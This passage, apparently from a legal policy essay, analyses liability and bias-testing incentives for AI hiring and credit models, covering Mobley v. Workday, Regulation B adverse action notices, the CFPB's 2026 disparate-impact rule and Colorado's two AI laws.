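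News about this ruling often cites the figure of 1.1 billion, which Chang describes as the number of applications Workday disclosed were processed during the relevant period. There were fewer applicants than applications, since Mobley alone filed more than a hundred. The figure also does not show how many applicants were over forty, or how many of them lost a job because of an AI recommendation. Workday speculated that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people. People of Color in Tech (2026) quotes Lin's reply that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" and Workday's response that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence".

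In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to cover two features, Spotlight and Fetch, from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform, and that the purchase came after the amended complaint. Lin rejected both objections and deferred the argument that HiredScore's algorithms work differently. The collective covers the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", whichever product does it. Chang explains that Workday can exclude a customer only by proving either that its AI gave that customer no scores or rankings or that the customer did not use them to screen anyone.

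In 2026, Workday next argued that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have agreed. A 2017 decision in Lin's own court went the other way, but Workday said that decision had deferred to the EEOC's interpretation and that *Loper Bright* had therefore undermined it. Chang and HR Dive report that Lin disagreed, finding that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit in the middle of the case. Discovery was still under way, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

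In June, Lin also let nationwide claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead. She reasoned that Workday had allegedly taken part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*).

The age ruling is probably the weakest point in the plaintiffs' case. If the Ninth Circuit sides with the other two appeals courts, the federal collective will end, although the agent theory could survive in the claims about race and disability. Even if the age claim survives, Workday might defend its model without the kind of validation study that the guidelines describe, because the ADEA excuses a practice based on a "reasonable factor other than age", an easier standard to meet than business necessity.

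The collective could still produce evidence that no single employer has. Workday has more than ten thousand large customers, and because it is the defendant, the plaintiffs can ask for pooled records that would show whether older applicants do worse across all those customers.

### Carrying out the employer's rule or taking part in the decision

Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not liable for its customers' hiring decisions. Lin answered that the software, as Mobley described it, was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but was taking part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

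She gave a spreadsheet as an example of software whose vendor is not an agent. An employer that used one to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over forty would be breaking the law, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the employer chose the rule and the program only applied it.

Much hiring software falls between the two. If a hospital sets the software to reject nurses who have no license, the software applies the hospital's rule. If the hospital asks for the fifty most promising nurses, the vendor's model determines what "promising" means. By this standard, CoreLogic's CrimSAFE is closer to the spreadsheet than to Workday's product as alleged, because the landlord fills in its grid of settings.

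The complaint cites a rejection that Mobley received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person read his application. But *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that a simple "knockout" question set by the employer could also explain the quick rejection. The plaintiffs will need Workday's records to show whether the software applied the employer's rule or Workday's.

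Lin's test has an advantage over one based on who made the final decision, because under her reasoning a vendor can take part in a decision just by recommending. The test also leaves the employer liable, since the employer still uses the practice and has to justify it. The agent theory therefore lets the applicant sue the vendor as well as the employer.

### Can an employer control a model it cannot inspect?

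An agent ordinarily acts under someone else's control. The vendor of a secret model therefore appears to have a good defense in arguing that it was an independent contractor, because the employer could not see the rules or direct how the model applied them. If courts accepted this argument, a vendor could reduce its liability by revealing less.

Chang argues that agency law blocks the defense, and that Lin's result does not need the EEOC's support. Since Congress did not define "agent" in Title VII, a court should give the word its common-law meaning, following *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992). The usual source for that meaning is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, which requires four things:

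- The principal (here the employer) agrees that the agent will act for it.
- The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
- The principal has a right of control.
- The agent agrees, or simply does the work.

Only the third element, control, is in real dispute for a bought model. The *Restatement* distinguishes having a right of control from using it, and someone can be a principal without controlling an agent's professional judgment. A client cannot dictate a lawyer's legal analysis but can give instructions or end the relationship. According to Chang, an employer using Workday keeps similar powers, since it can cancel the contract, turn features off, audit the results or override a rejection. Chang calls the arrangement "Functional Control Inversion" because the employer holds the formal right of control while the vendor's model does the screening.

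The case against vendors can survive *Loper Bright* because the argument from "any agent" rests on the statute, not on the deference to agencies that the decision ended. The EEOC's removal of its AI guidance doesn't affect that argument either.

The account of control is less convincing. Almost every business customer can cancel a contract or ignore a supplier's advice, so if those powers are enough, most suppliers would meet the requirement. Chang distinguishes Workday from a spreadsheet company by "decisional weight", meaning how far the vendor's output determines who advances. That test is sensible, but it is not among the *Restatement*'s four elements. It comes from Lin's reasoning about delegated functions, which no federal appeals court has yet ruled on in this case.

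Workday's main precedent is *Miller v. Maxwell's International Inc.* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII, even though the statute mentions agents. Lin distinguished it because the court had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and Workday is a large corporation. Chang adds that other appeals courts have let plaintiffs sue outside organizations as agents of an employer. Those decisions support Lin's ruling but, unlike *Miller*, they do not bind her. The case for vendor liability in California therefore depends on whether the Ninth Circuit accepts her distinction.

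Another objection is that such liability would cripple companies that sell software as a service. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have operated under agency liability for decades, and that contracts can divide the cost between vendor and customer. The comparison is imperfect because a recruiter knows why it rejected someone, whereas a software vendor may face claims over thousands of customers' decisions that it never saw. But the vendor is also the company that can test the model once for all its customers.

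### Recommendations that recruiters rarely override

HiredScore's features produce recommendations, which the employer's recruiters then review. For Chang, the vendor is an agent if recruiters rubber-stamp the output, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. This distinction would matter if, for example, a model gave its top grade to 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 150 of 1,000 older ones, and recruiters then chose which files to open.

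| Recruiters' practice | Younger applicants' files opened | Older applicants' files opened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open only top-graded files | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Open 90% of top-graded files and 10% of the rest | 340 | 220 | 0.65 |
| Open 60% of top-graded files and 40% of the rest | 460 | 430 | 0.93 |

The model creates a 15-percentage-point gap between the groups. The gap after review is 15 points multiplied by the difference between the two opening rates. In the second row that difference is 80 points, so a 12-point gap remains even though recruiters overrode the model in hundreds of cases. In the third row the difference is 20 points, so the gap falls to 3 points.

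The example helps both sides in *Mobley*. It supports Chang's view that a formal right to ignore a recommendation means little if recruiters rarely use it. It also supports Workday's objection to a single nationwide case, since the same model can produce a large disparity at one employer and a negligible one at another. Lin replied that the applicants share an earlier injury, because the recommendations made all of them compete "on unequal footing." That shared injury is enough to send out notices. After discovery, Workday will probably argue that in cases like the third row, the recommendation made little difference to who got a job.

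Chang suggests using public evidence in a complaint, such as a vendor's advertised cut in recruiters' screening time. Such a claim is informative because review takes work. Recruiters in the third row open 890 files instead of 560, and customers buy the product to avoid opening files.

Some developers fall outside the theory. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and an employer downloads and runs the model, neither has agreed that the developer will act for the employer. Chang concludes that only the employer is liable. The employer can test how the model behaves because it holds the whole model, but the developer may still withhold information about the training data. If a start-up adapts the open model and sells a screening service, the start-up could be an agent while the original developer is not. The start-up and its customers would then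 have to deal with any bias that came from the original model, and the developer would face no liability to make it look for that bias.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, uses a different legal approach against a vendor whose product only makes recommendations. The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, which regulate companies that compile reports on people. Chang thinks they chose these laws because Eightfold has a lesser role in decisions. They may also have chosen them because the laws concern what applicants can find out and correct, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove a disparity without the vendor's data.

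### Can a vendor escape by handing back the final decision?

A vendor that wants to avoid being an agent can respond to *Mobley* by renaming a rejection a "low match", requiring a recruiter to click before it goes out, and writing into the contract that the customer makes all decisions. These changes would cost little and might not alter who gets an interview.

They could work under a test based on the final decision, but they are less useful under Lin's, because she counted recommendations as participation and defined the collective by what the software does. The real relationship also matters under the *Restatement*, whatever the contract calls it. A vendor would do better to change how much recruiters rely on its product, for instance by showing them a random sample of low-graded files. A legal test that led vendors to do this would reduce the harm.

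Telling real changes from cosmetic ones requires records of how often recruiters depart from the recommendations. A vendor can choose not to keep these records, and whether this helps the vendor depends on who has the burden of proof. In the July 2025 order, Workday had to show that a customer did not use the AI features before it could exclude that customer, so missing records would hurt Workday. They would help it if plaintiffs at trial must prove that recruiters followed the recommendations. A court could avoid rewarding missing records by drawing an inference against the party that could have kept the data, as the Uniform Guidelines allow agencies to do when an employer has not tracked its own selection rates.

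A vendor would have a stronger argument against liability if it let customers set the weights themselves. It could give each employer sliders for experience, education and skills, then say that it only carries out the employer's criteria. The employer would at least know what the model considers. But each customer could create a different version, and a test of the standard model would show little about any of them. If the vendor's argument succeeded, applicants would be unable to sue the party best able to test the software.

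The applicant could still sue the employer, which would have chosen the weights and would have to justify them. That protects the applicant only if the employer actually bears the burden of justification. On the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, the employer's version of the software would be presumed job-related. If the vendor had also succeeded in handing the decision back to the employer, neither company would have much reason to test the software.

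### California's rule on agents and testing

California's employment regulations of October 2025 partly settle this by defining an "agent" to include anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer". The definition, which Chang quotes, covers decisions made wholly or partly through an automated system. Including partly automated decisions makes it harder for a vendor to avoid agent status by leaving the last step to a recruiter. But the wording does not specify how large the automated part must be, so a vendor whose software gives employers sliders to set can still argue that it performed no hiring function.

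The regulations, Lin's orders and the plaintiffs' latest complaint agree, but they are less independent than Chang suggests. California completed its regulations after Lin's July 2024 order, and the plaintiffs wrote their complaint to fit her reasoning. The regulations matter more as binding state law than as confirmation of the federal theory.

Under California's rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is also relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defense against it. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the company did in response. California does not require testing, unlike New York City, which requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools.

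An employer that tested its model and fixed the problem can cite both in its defense. An employer that got a bad result and kept using the model without fixing it can expect little credit, whereas a safe harbor that required only an audit would protect it. An employer or vendor that never tested the model has to explain why.

The drawback is that the regulations don't specify how much testing is enough, so a small employer could pay for an audit and still lose. A safe harbor with a fixed list of tests would be more predictable, but vendors would also know exactly when they could stop testing.

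The rules may affect applicants well beyond California. If Lin's June 2026 ruling stands, a person rejected in Ohio by an Ohio employer could sue a vendor under California law because the vendor is headquartered in California. Many AI developers are headquartered there, so they would have a reason to test their hiring models even for customers in states that impose no requirements on developers.

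## Credit: lenders who must explain decisions made with bought models

Under HUD's 2019 proposal, a landlord could have defended itself by saying it had no access to the factors in a vendor's score, but a lender that turns down a loan has to name those factors to the applicant. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s law that bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits, and from Regulation B, the rule that implements it. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011.

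### What a lender must tell an applicant it turns down

A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse action notice* that gives the specific, principal reasons or explains how the applicant can get them. Under section 1002.9, a lender cannot simply write that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) carried this section over from the Federal Reserve's version.

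The lender owes this explanation no matter who built the model. Another federal law requires lenders to pass on the main factors that lowered a credit score they used, and credit-scoring companies supply these factors with the score. But under the official interpretations of Regulation B in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), passing on these factors does not satisfy ECOA. A lender that feeds a bought credit score, income and rent into a second model has to explain its own decision.

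Lenders can still give explanations with little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's residence was too short or why it matters. It does not have to reveal any weights, and according to the interpretations, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

### Turning a score into reasons

Regulation B lets lenders choose how to derive the reasons for a denial from an applicant's score. Its official interpretations describe two acceptable methods, and both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

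| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 72 | 2 | 90 | 20 |
| Card balances | 50 | 60 | 10 | 65 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 30 | None | 32 | None |
| Total | 180 | 202 | | 222 | |

The first method gives length of credit history as the main reason, and the second gives payment history. Both are true, but an applicant who reads "payment history" would not guess that people who barely passed got almost the same number of points for it. If the lender lists three reasons, the two methods produce the same list in a different order.

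A scorecard like this one adds up separate points, so anyone who has it can work out the shortfalls. But in many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose a vendor's model gives a typical successful borrower 700 and the pass mark is 650. Unlike that borrower, an applicant has high card balances, a short credit history and a new job. The model deducts 80 points for high balances, a short history or both, and 30 points for the new job, so the applicant scores 590.

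One way to explain the refusal is to correct each input separately and see how far the score rises. Correcting only the balances or only the credit history changes nothing, because either problem alone lowers the score by 80 points. Correcting the job raises the score by 30 points, so this method attributes the refusal to the new job alone. Another common method, *Shapley values*, averages each input's effect over every order in which the three differences could be introduced. It assigns 40 points each to balances and credit history and 30 to the job.

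An applicant who trusted the first explanation and stayed in the job would reach 620 and fail again. Fixing both the balances and the history would raise the score to 670, which passes. The second explanation is more useful here, although it doesn't show that an applicant who fixed only one of the two would still fail.

A lender without the model's code can run the first test by submitting altered applications. The second test requires eight combinations for a model with three inputs but more than a billion for one with thirty, so software has to approximate the result. The lender therefore needs the vendor to provide either access to run such tests or ready-made reasons with evidence that they are accurate.

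### The circulars on complex models

In a circular of May 2022, the CFPB said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defense. It also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

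A second CFPB circular (2023) concerned the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms. Lenders using AI may not tick the closest item if it does not accurately identify the reason for the decision. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

Circulars are guidance, so a later CFPB can withdraw them without asking for public comment, but lenders would still have to explain their decisions under ECOA and section 1002.9. The CFPB left section 1002.9 alone when it rewrote other parts of Regulation B in 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

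The duty to explain credit decisions gives developers a commercial reason to make models explainable, because a model that yields no reasons is hard to sell to lenders. It does much less to uncover discrimination. Each applicant sees only their own reasons, so even if every notice were accurate, applicants could not tell from them that the model refused one group twice as often as another. A lender can also buy plausible reasons from a vendor without checking them, and few applicants could tell.

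### When a lender may rely on someone else's scoring system

Regulation B also contains a rule about relying on a vendor, though a narrow one. Lenders may not score applicants by race or sex, but they may use age as a predictive factor if their scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Even then, the system may not count an older applicant's age against them. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets four conditions:

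- The data compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- The purpose of the system is to judge creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests.
- The developer built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
- Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

A lender may get such a system from another company or build one on other lenders' data. A lender with too few loans of its own to validate the system at the start may begin using it, but must validate it after gaining enough experience. If the system fails that test, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it still works for others.

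Suppose a credit union buys a scoring system trained on loans from forty lenders. The vendor's figures show default rates of 2% among high scorers and 10% among low scorers. After two years, the credit union finds a rate of 6% in both groups among its own borrowers. The score does not predict risk among this credit union's members, so the credit union can no longer use age in it, even if the vendor's study was sound.

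The commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) keeps the lender responsible for validating a bought system on its own data. It suggests comparing delinquency rates across score bands, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the people the developer used to validate the system. It does not specify how often a lender must do this.

This is a much better model for a safe harbor than HUD's 2019 vendor-reliance defense. A small lender can start with a bought system, which answers the complaint that only large firms could afford to comply, but the lender has to find out later whether the system works. The weaknesses are that "sufficient" experience is vague and that the test covers only prediction, so a system could pass while refusing far more people from one group. A lender that never uses age also has little to lose by failing.

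Bank supervisors ask for more. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised banks to manage purchased models by the same principles as their own. They said a bank should get evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model, compare the model's predictions with the bank's own results, and plan for what to do if the vendor withdraws the model. In 2023, federal bank regulators added in further guidance that hiring a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility.

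These expectations create demand for vendors' test results, but they are mainly meant to protect banks from bad models, and many lenders are not banks. The CFPB estimates that Regulation B covers about 12,000 depository institutions, such as banks and credit unions, and 482,000 other creditors.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

A developer that trains a model twice, with different random starting values or slightly different inputs, can get two models that predict repayment equally well but approve different people. The two models can also affect protected groups differently. In this invented example, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for loans, each of three models approves 1,100 of them, and 5% of each model's approved borrowers default.

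| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 650 | 450 | 0.69 |
| B | 620 | 480 | 0.77 |
| C | 590 | 510 | 0.86 |

If defaults cost the same under each model, the lender earns the same from all three. A developer that stops after training A never finds C, and 60 more Black applicants go without a loan for no business reason. Under Regulation B's old commentary, a lender could defend a practice with a disparate impact only if less disparate means could not reasonably serve its business need "as well", so A would have been hard to defend once someone had found C.

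Choosing C also means that 60 fewer white applicants get loans. This is the strongest objection to such searches, because the developer picks a model by looking at its results for each race. Supporters can reply that none of the models uses race to score applicants, and that nobody was entitled to be scored by A, which the developer happened to train first. It is uncertain how courts would treat a deliberate choice of C.

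A search also needs data on race, which Regulation B generally forbids lenders from requesting for loans other than mortgages. Lenders therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses, a technique called proxy analysis.

Banks and credit unions use Upstart's AI model to approve personal loans, and Upstart let outsiders carry out this kind of search. In 2020, after criticism of its use of education data, the company agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center to have the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. In reports published from 2021 to 2024, the monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and explored alternative models with smaller gaps.

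The final report, published in March 2024, recorded an impasse over when an alternative model performs well enough. The monitor wanted to treat two models as equivalent if their difference in accuracy fell within the normal uncertainty of measurement. Upstart gave more weight to small measured losses in accuracy. Suppose a model's default rate averages 5.0% but ranges from 4.8% to 5.2% in repeated tests, and an alternative averages 5.1%. The monitor would treat them as equal. But on $1 billion of loans, the extra 0.1 percentage points of defaults would be $1 million, and Upstart has to persuade banks to fund those loans.

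I think the monitor had the better rule for a single comparison, since a lender cannot claim to need an advantage it cannot reliably detect. Upstart's worry is stronger if a developer must give up such an advantage at every update, because small losses add up. Either way, the model had now been examined. The parties disagreed because no law defines how close two models' performance must be for one to count as doing "as well" as the other.

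In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact, had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and had sent inaccurate reasons for denials. Earnest also agreed to set up written policies and oversight for its models, including fair-lending tests.

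No court ruled on the allegations, and the case concerned a lender's own underwriting system. But the college default rate shows why explaining a decision can't replace testing the system. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that their college's default rate counted against them without ever learning how using that rate affected approval rates by race.

### The 2026 rule against effects liability

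Since 1977, Regulation B had directed lenders to *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. The CFPB removed that language in a rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. Regulation B now includes the sentence "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral criterion violates the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favor or disfavor people based on that trait.

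ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, while the Fair Housing Act also prohibits conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Because ECOA lacks such results-based wording, the CFPB concludes that Congress banned only intentional discrimination. It gives little weight to a 1976 report in which a Senate committee told courts to use *Griggs* as a guide in credit cases, reasoning that Congress enacts statutes, not committee reports.

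*Inclusive Communities* complicates this argument because the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims there under two sections of the Fair Housing Act, and the one on real-estate loans lacks the results-based wording. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate impact liability, and that ECOA has nothing similar. This is reasonable but not decisive, since the Court did not say that a statute must contain such a sign. The Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims. The Ninth Circuit accepted them in 1982, and two other appeals courts have assumed without deciding that they are available.

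Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 but, according to NCLC, did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed in Boston on October 29. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the second suit, and Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is among the firms in the first.

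The CFPB also gave policy reasons. It shared HUD's worry about race-conscious decisions, and added that the burden on AI developers and users could hold back models that would extend credit to more people. It expected lenders to save, among other things, the time they spend "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate-impact risk and evaluating alternatives. It had no data to estimate the savings.

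Some lenders wanted to keep testing and asked the CFPB to confirm that they may use proxy analysis. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A cautious lender is now worse off than before because it has less legal need to estimate applicants' race and no assurance that doing so is safe.

### What still gives lenders a reason to test

The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. Applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans depend on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, therefore warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

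State protection also faces a legal challenge. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Federal Trade Commission had ended its own disparate-impact enforcement the month before (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

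Outsiders will also have less data on lending decisions. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary of recent changes, notes that a separate May 2026 rule dropped prices and denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders must report. A rejected business can still learn why it was denied, but researchers cannot use that reporting system to compare denial reasons across thousands of applicants.

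One trade group told the CFPB that lenders need no liability because they already want to lend to everyone who is creditworthy. Lenders do have a reason to avoid a model that wrongly refuses good borrowers, since they lose that business. But models A and C above earn the same profit, and when several models are equally accurate, profit gives a lender no reason to look for the one with the smaller disparity.

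### Is this worse for testing than a safe harbor?

Under the 2026 reading of ECOA, nobody is liable for unintended effects, whoever built the model. Removing this liability weakens testing more than a safe harbor that depends on testing would, because lenders have no reason to accept an audit in exchange for protection from a claim they no longer face. The removal also goes further than an unconditional defense for relying on a vendor, which would excuse lenders that buy models but not those that build their own, and might still let applicants sue the vendor.

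How much this matters depends on the lender. In the earlier illustration, testing paid only if the expected liability for an unfixed model was above about $233,000. A mortgage lender with an expected liability of $300,000 under the Fair Housing Act would keep testing. If a third of its lending liability came instead from car loans in states without effects liability, the remaining $200,000 would not justify the audit. The lender would then stop testing a model it also uses for mortgages, and mortgage applicants would lose the benefit of the test even though the law protecting them had not changed.

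ECOA's intent standard also makes it safer for a lender not to examine a model it buys, a problem that a well-designed safe harbor avoids. A lender that never examined the model can say it did not know that an input was a proxy for race, and so cannot have intended the result. But if it tested the model, found the proxy and kept it, a plaintiff has some evidence of intent, even though knowing about an effect is not the same as wanting it. ECOA offers only a limited privilege for some self-tests.

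Lenders that stop testing their models may be protected even if the lawsuits succeed. ECOA shields good-faith conduct "in conformity with" an official CFPB rule or interpretation, even if a court later finds that rule or interpretation invalid. A plaintiff could reply that the 2026 rule permits lenders to ignore disparities but does not require them to, so using an untested model is not conduct "in conformity with" the rule. If courts reject that argument, a lender that never tested its model could escape ECOA liability for disparities the model caused while the rule was in force.

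## Colorado's two AI laws: from a presumption of care to shared fault

A state can require the testing that federal credit law no longer encourages. Colorado passed such a requirement in 2024 and repealed it in 2026, before it took effect. The replacement makes developers and deployers share liability when the use of a model leads to unlawful discrimination, but it does not require anyone to test a model.

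The first law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Many technology companies feared its costs and, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, worried that it would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state. The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement that April, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

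### The 2024 act: a presumption for companies that complied

Under the 2024 act, developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce this duty. If a company met the act's more specific requirements, the court would have presumed that it took reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise.

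For a developer, most of those requirements concerned documents. It had to tell customers about the system's known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, the type of training data, and how it had evaluated the system for discrimination before selling it. If its own testing later showed that the system had probably caused discrimination, the developer had 90 days to warn the attorney general and all known customers.

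A deployer had to run a risk-management program and complete an annual impact assessment that analyzed the risks of discrimination and described the steps taken to reduce them. The assessment needed to include only information "reasonably known by or available to the deployer", so a deployer could complete one even if the model's vendor had told it very little. But the deployer also had to check each year that the system was not causing discrimination. The act prescribed no statistical test for this check, though a deployer probably could not do it honestly without comparing outcomes by group.

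The presumption applied only when the attorney general sued. A rejected applicant could still bring a claim under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, the state's main civil rights law, and the employer could not defeat it by producing an impact assessment. The 2024 act therefore gave employers another reason to test their systems, in addition to the existing risk of private lawsuits. HUD's 2019 defenses, by contrast, would have ended private suits.

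### A defense for finding and fixing a violation

A company that had violated the act could still defeat the attorney general's case with an affirmative defense. It had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through adversarial testing, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged from users. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with a recognized risk framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework combined with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Texas has a similar defense for companies that test their systems.

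Unlike HUD's vendor-reliance defense, this defense was available only to a company that had found a problem and fixed it. That condition leads the employer in the earlier illustration to do both. The main uncertainty was what counted as a cure. Correcting a lending model in June does not help applicants the lender wrongly refused in March, and the act did not specify whether the lender had to reconsider them.

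The defense also gave some protection to companies that found problems themselves, which offset a possible reason not to test. Deployers had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their system had caused discrimination, so without that protection, it would have been safer not to look.

### The exemption for small deployers

The 2024 act excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the yearly check. They still owed reasonable care, notices to applicants and reports to the attorney general. To keep the exemption, a small deployer had to meet three main conditions:

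- It did not train the system on its own data.
- It used the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed.
- It gave consumers any impact assessment that the developer had completed and provided, if that assessment covered much the same ground as the one the deployer was excused from.

The first condition has a sound basis, even though it seems to reward deployers for not engaging with the model. Suppose a property manager with 20 employees retrains a screening model on data about its past tenants. The developer's assessment no longer describes the model the manager is using, so somebody has to assess the new version. The condition still allowed the manager to test the model on its own applicants, because testing a model is different from training it. A manager that retrained the model to correct a disparity lost the exemption, but it could ask the developer to make the correction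 instead.

The third condition could have led small deployers to ask their vendors for documents, but the word "any" weakened that incentive. On the most natural reading, a small deployer whose vendor had provided no assessment had nothing to share and was still exempt. A deployer that asked for an assessment and received a damaging one would have had to show it to applicants, which was a reason not to ask. On a stricter reading, the exemption depended on having an assessment to share, so every small landlord would have had to get one from its vendor to qualify. The legislature repealed the act before a court had to choose between these readings.

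The exemption's effect would have depended largely on the vendor's other customers. A vendor that also sold to large companies had to give them the information they needed for their own assessments, and could have given small customers the same material at almost no extra cost. That would have been a sensible division of labor. But if a vendor sold only to small landlords, none of its customers had to assess the model. The developer still had to use reasonable care and describe its own testing, but nobody had to study the model's effects on actual tenants.

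An exempt deployer could apparently also have claimed the presumption of reasonable care, since it had complied with every duty that applied to it. A small landlord could then have been presumed careful after sending the required notices, without looking at the model's results. The presumption would have applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, however, not in a rejected tenant's own lawsuit.

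### What the 2026 act removed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) governs "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision in most of the same fields. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments among the provisions the legislature dropped. The legislature also dropped the presumption, the affirmative defense and the small-deployer exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the new duties apply regardless of an organization's size.

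Deployers now mainly owe people information. They must give notice before using a covered system. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it, and explain how to correct false data and request human review. On request, they must name the product and its developer, which removes an obstacle that EPIC identified in 2019. Applicants still don't learn how the model treats other people.

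The attorney general must normally give a company notice and 60 days to cure a violation before suing. Companies had to find the problem themselves to use the 2024 act's defense, but under the new act they can wait for the attorney general to find it. The cure period expires in 2030. Until then, the attorney general may skip it for repeated or knowing violations, but will often find it hard to show what a company knew.

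The legislature expected little enforcement work. It gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the act would require two fifths of one full-time position. The duties apply for only half of that year, but even a full-time lawyer could examine few of the models in use across the state.

### A developer that never tests has less to disclose

The 2024 act required developers to disclose limitations that were "known or reasonably foreseeable". The 2026 act requires them to disclose only known limitations, and drops the requirement to explain how they evaluated the system for discrimination. If a model has a disparity that any competent test would reveal, the developer now has to disclose it only if the developer knows about it.

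| What the developer did | Disclosure duty under the 2024 act | Disclosure duty under the 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, found the disparity and disclosed it | Met | Met |
| Tested, found the disparity and hid it | Violated | Violated |
| Never tested | Violated, if it disclosed no such risk | Met |

The rule in the last row clearly favors untested models over tested ones. Testing gives a developer something to disclose, which may put customers off, while a developer that does not test can truthfully report no known limitations.

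The act creates a similar problem further upstream, because a company does not count as a developer if its component ends up in a covered product without its "actual knowledge". A firm that licenses a general language model therefore has a reason not to ask whether its customers use it to rank job applicants. A company can't sensibly document a use it has never heard of, but a standard based on what the company should have known would have met that concern without making it safer not to ask.

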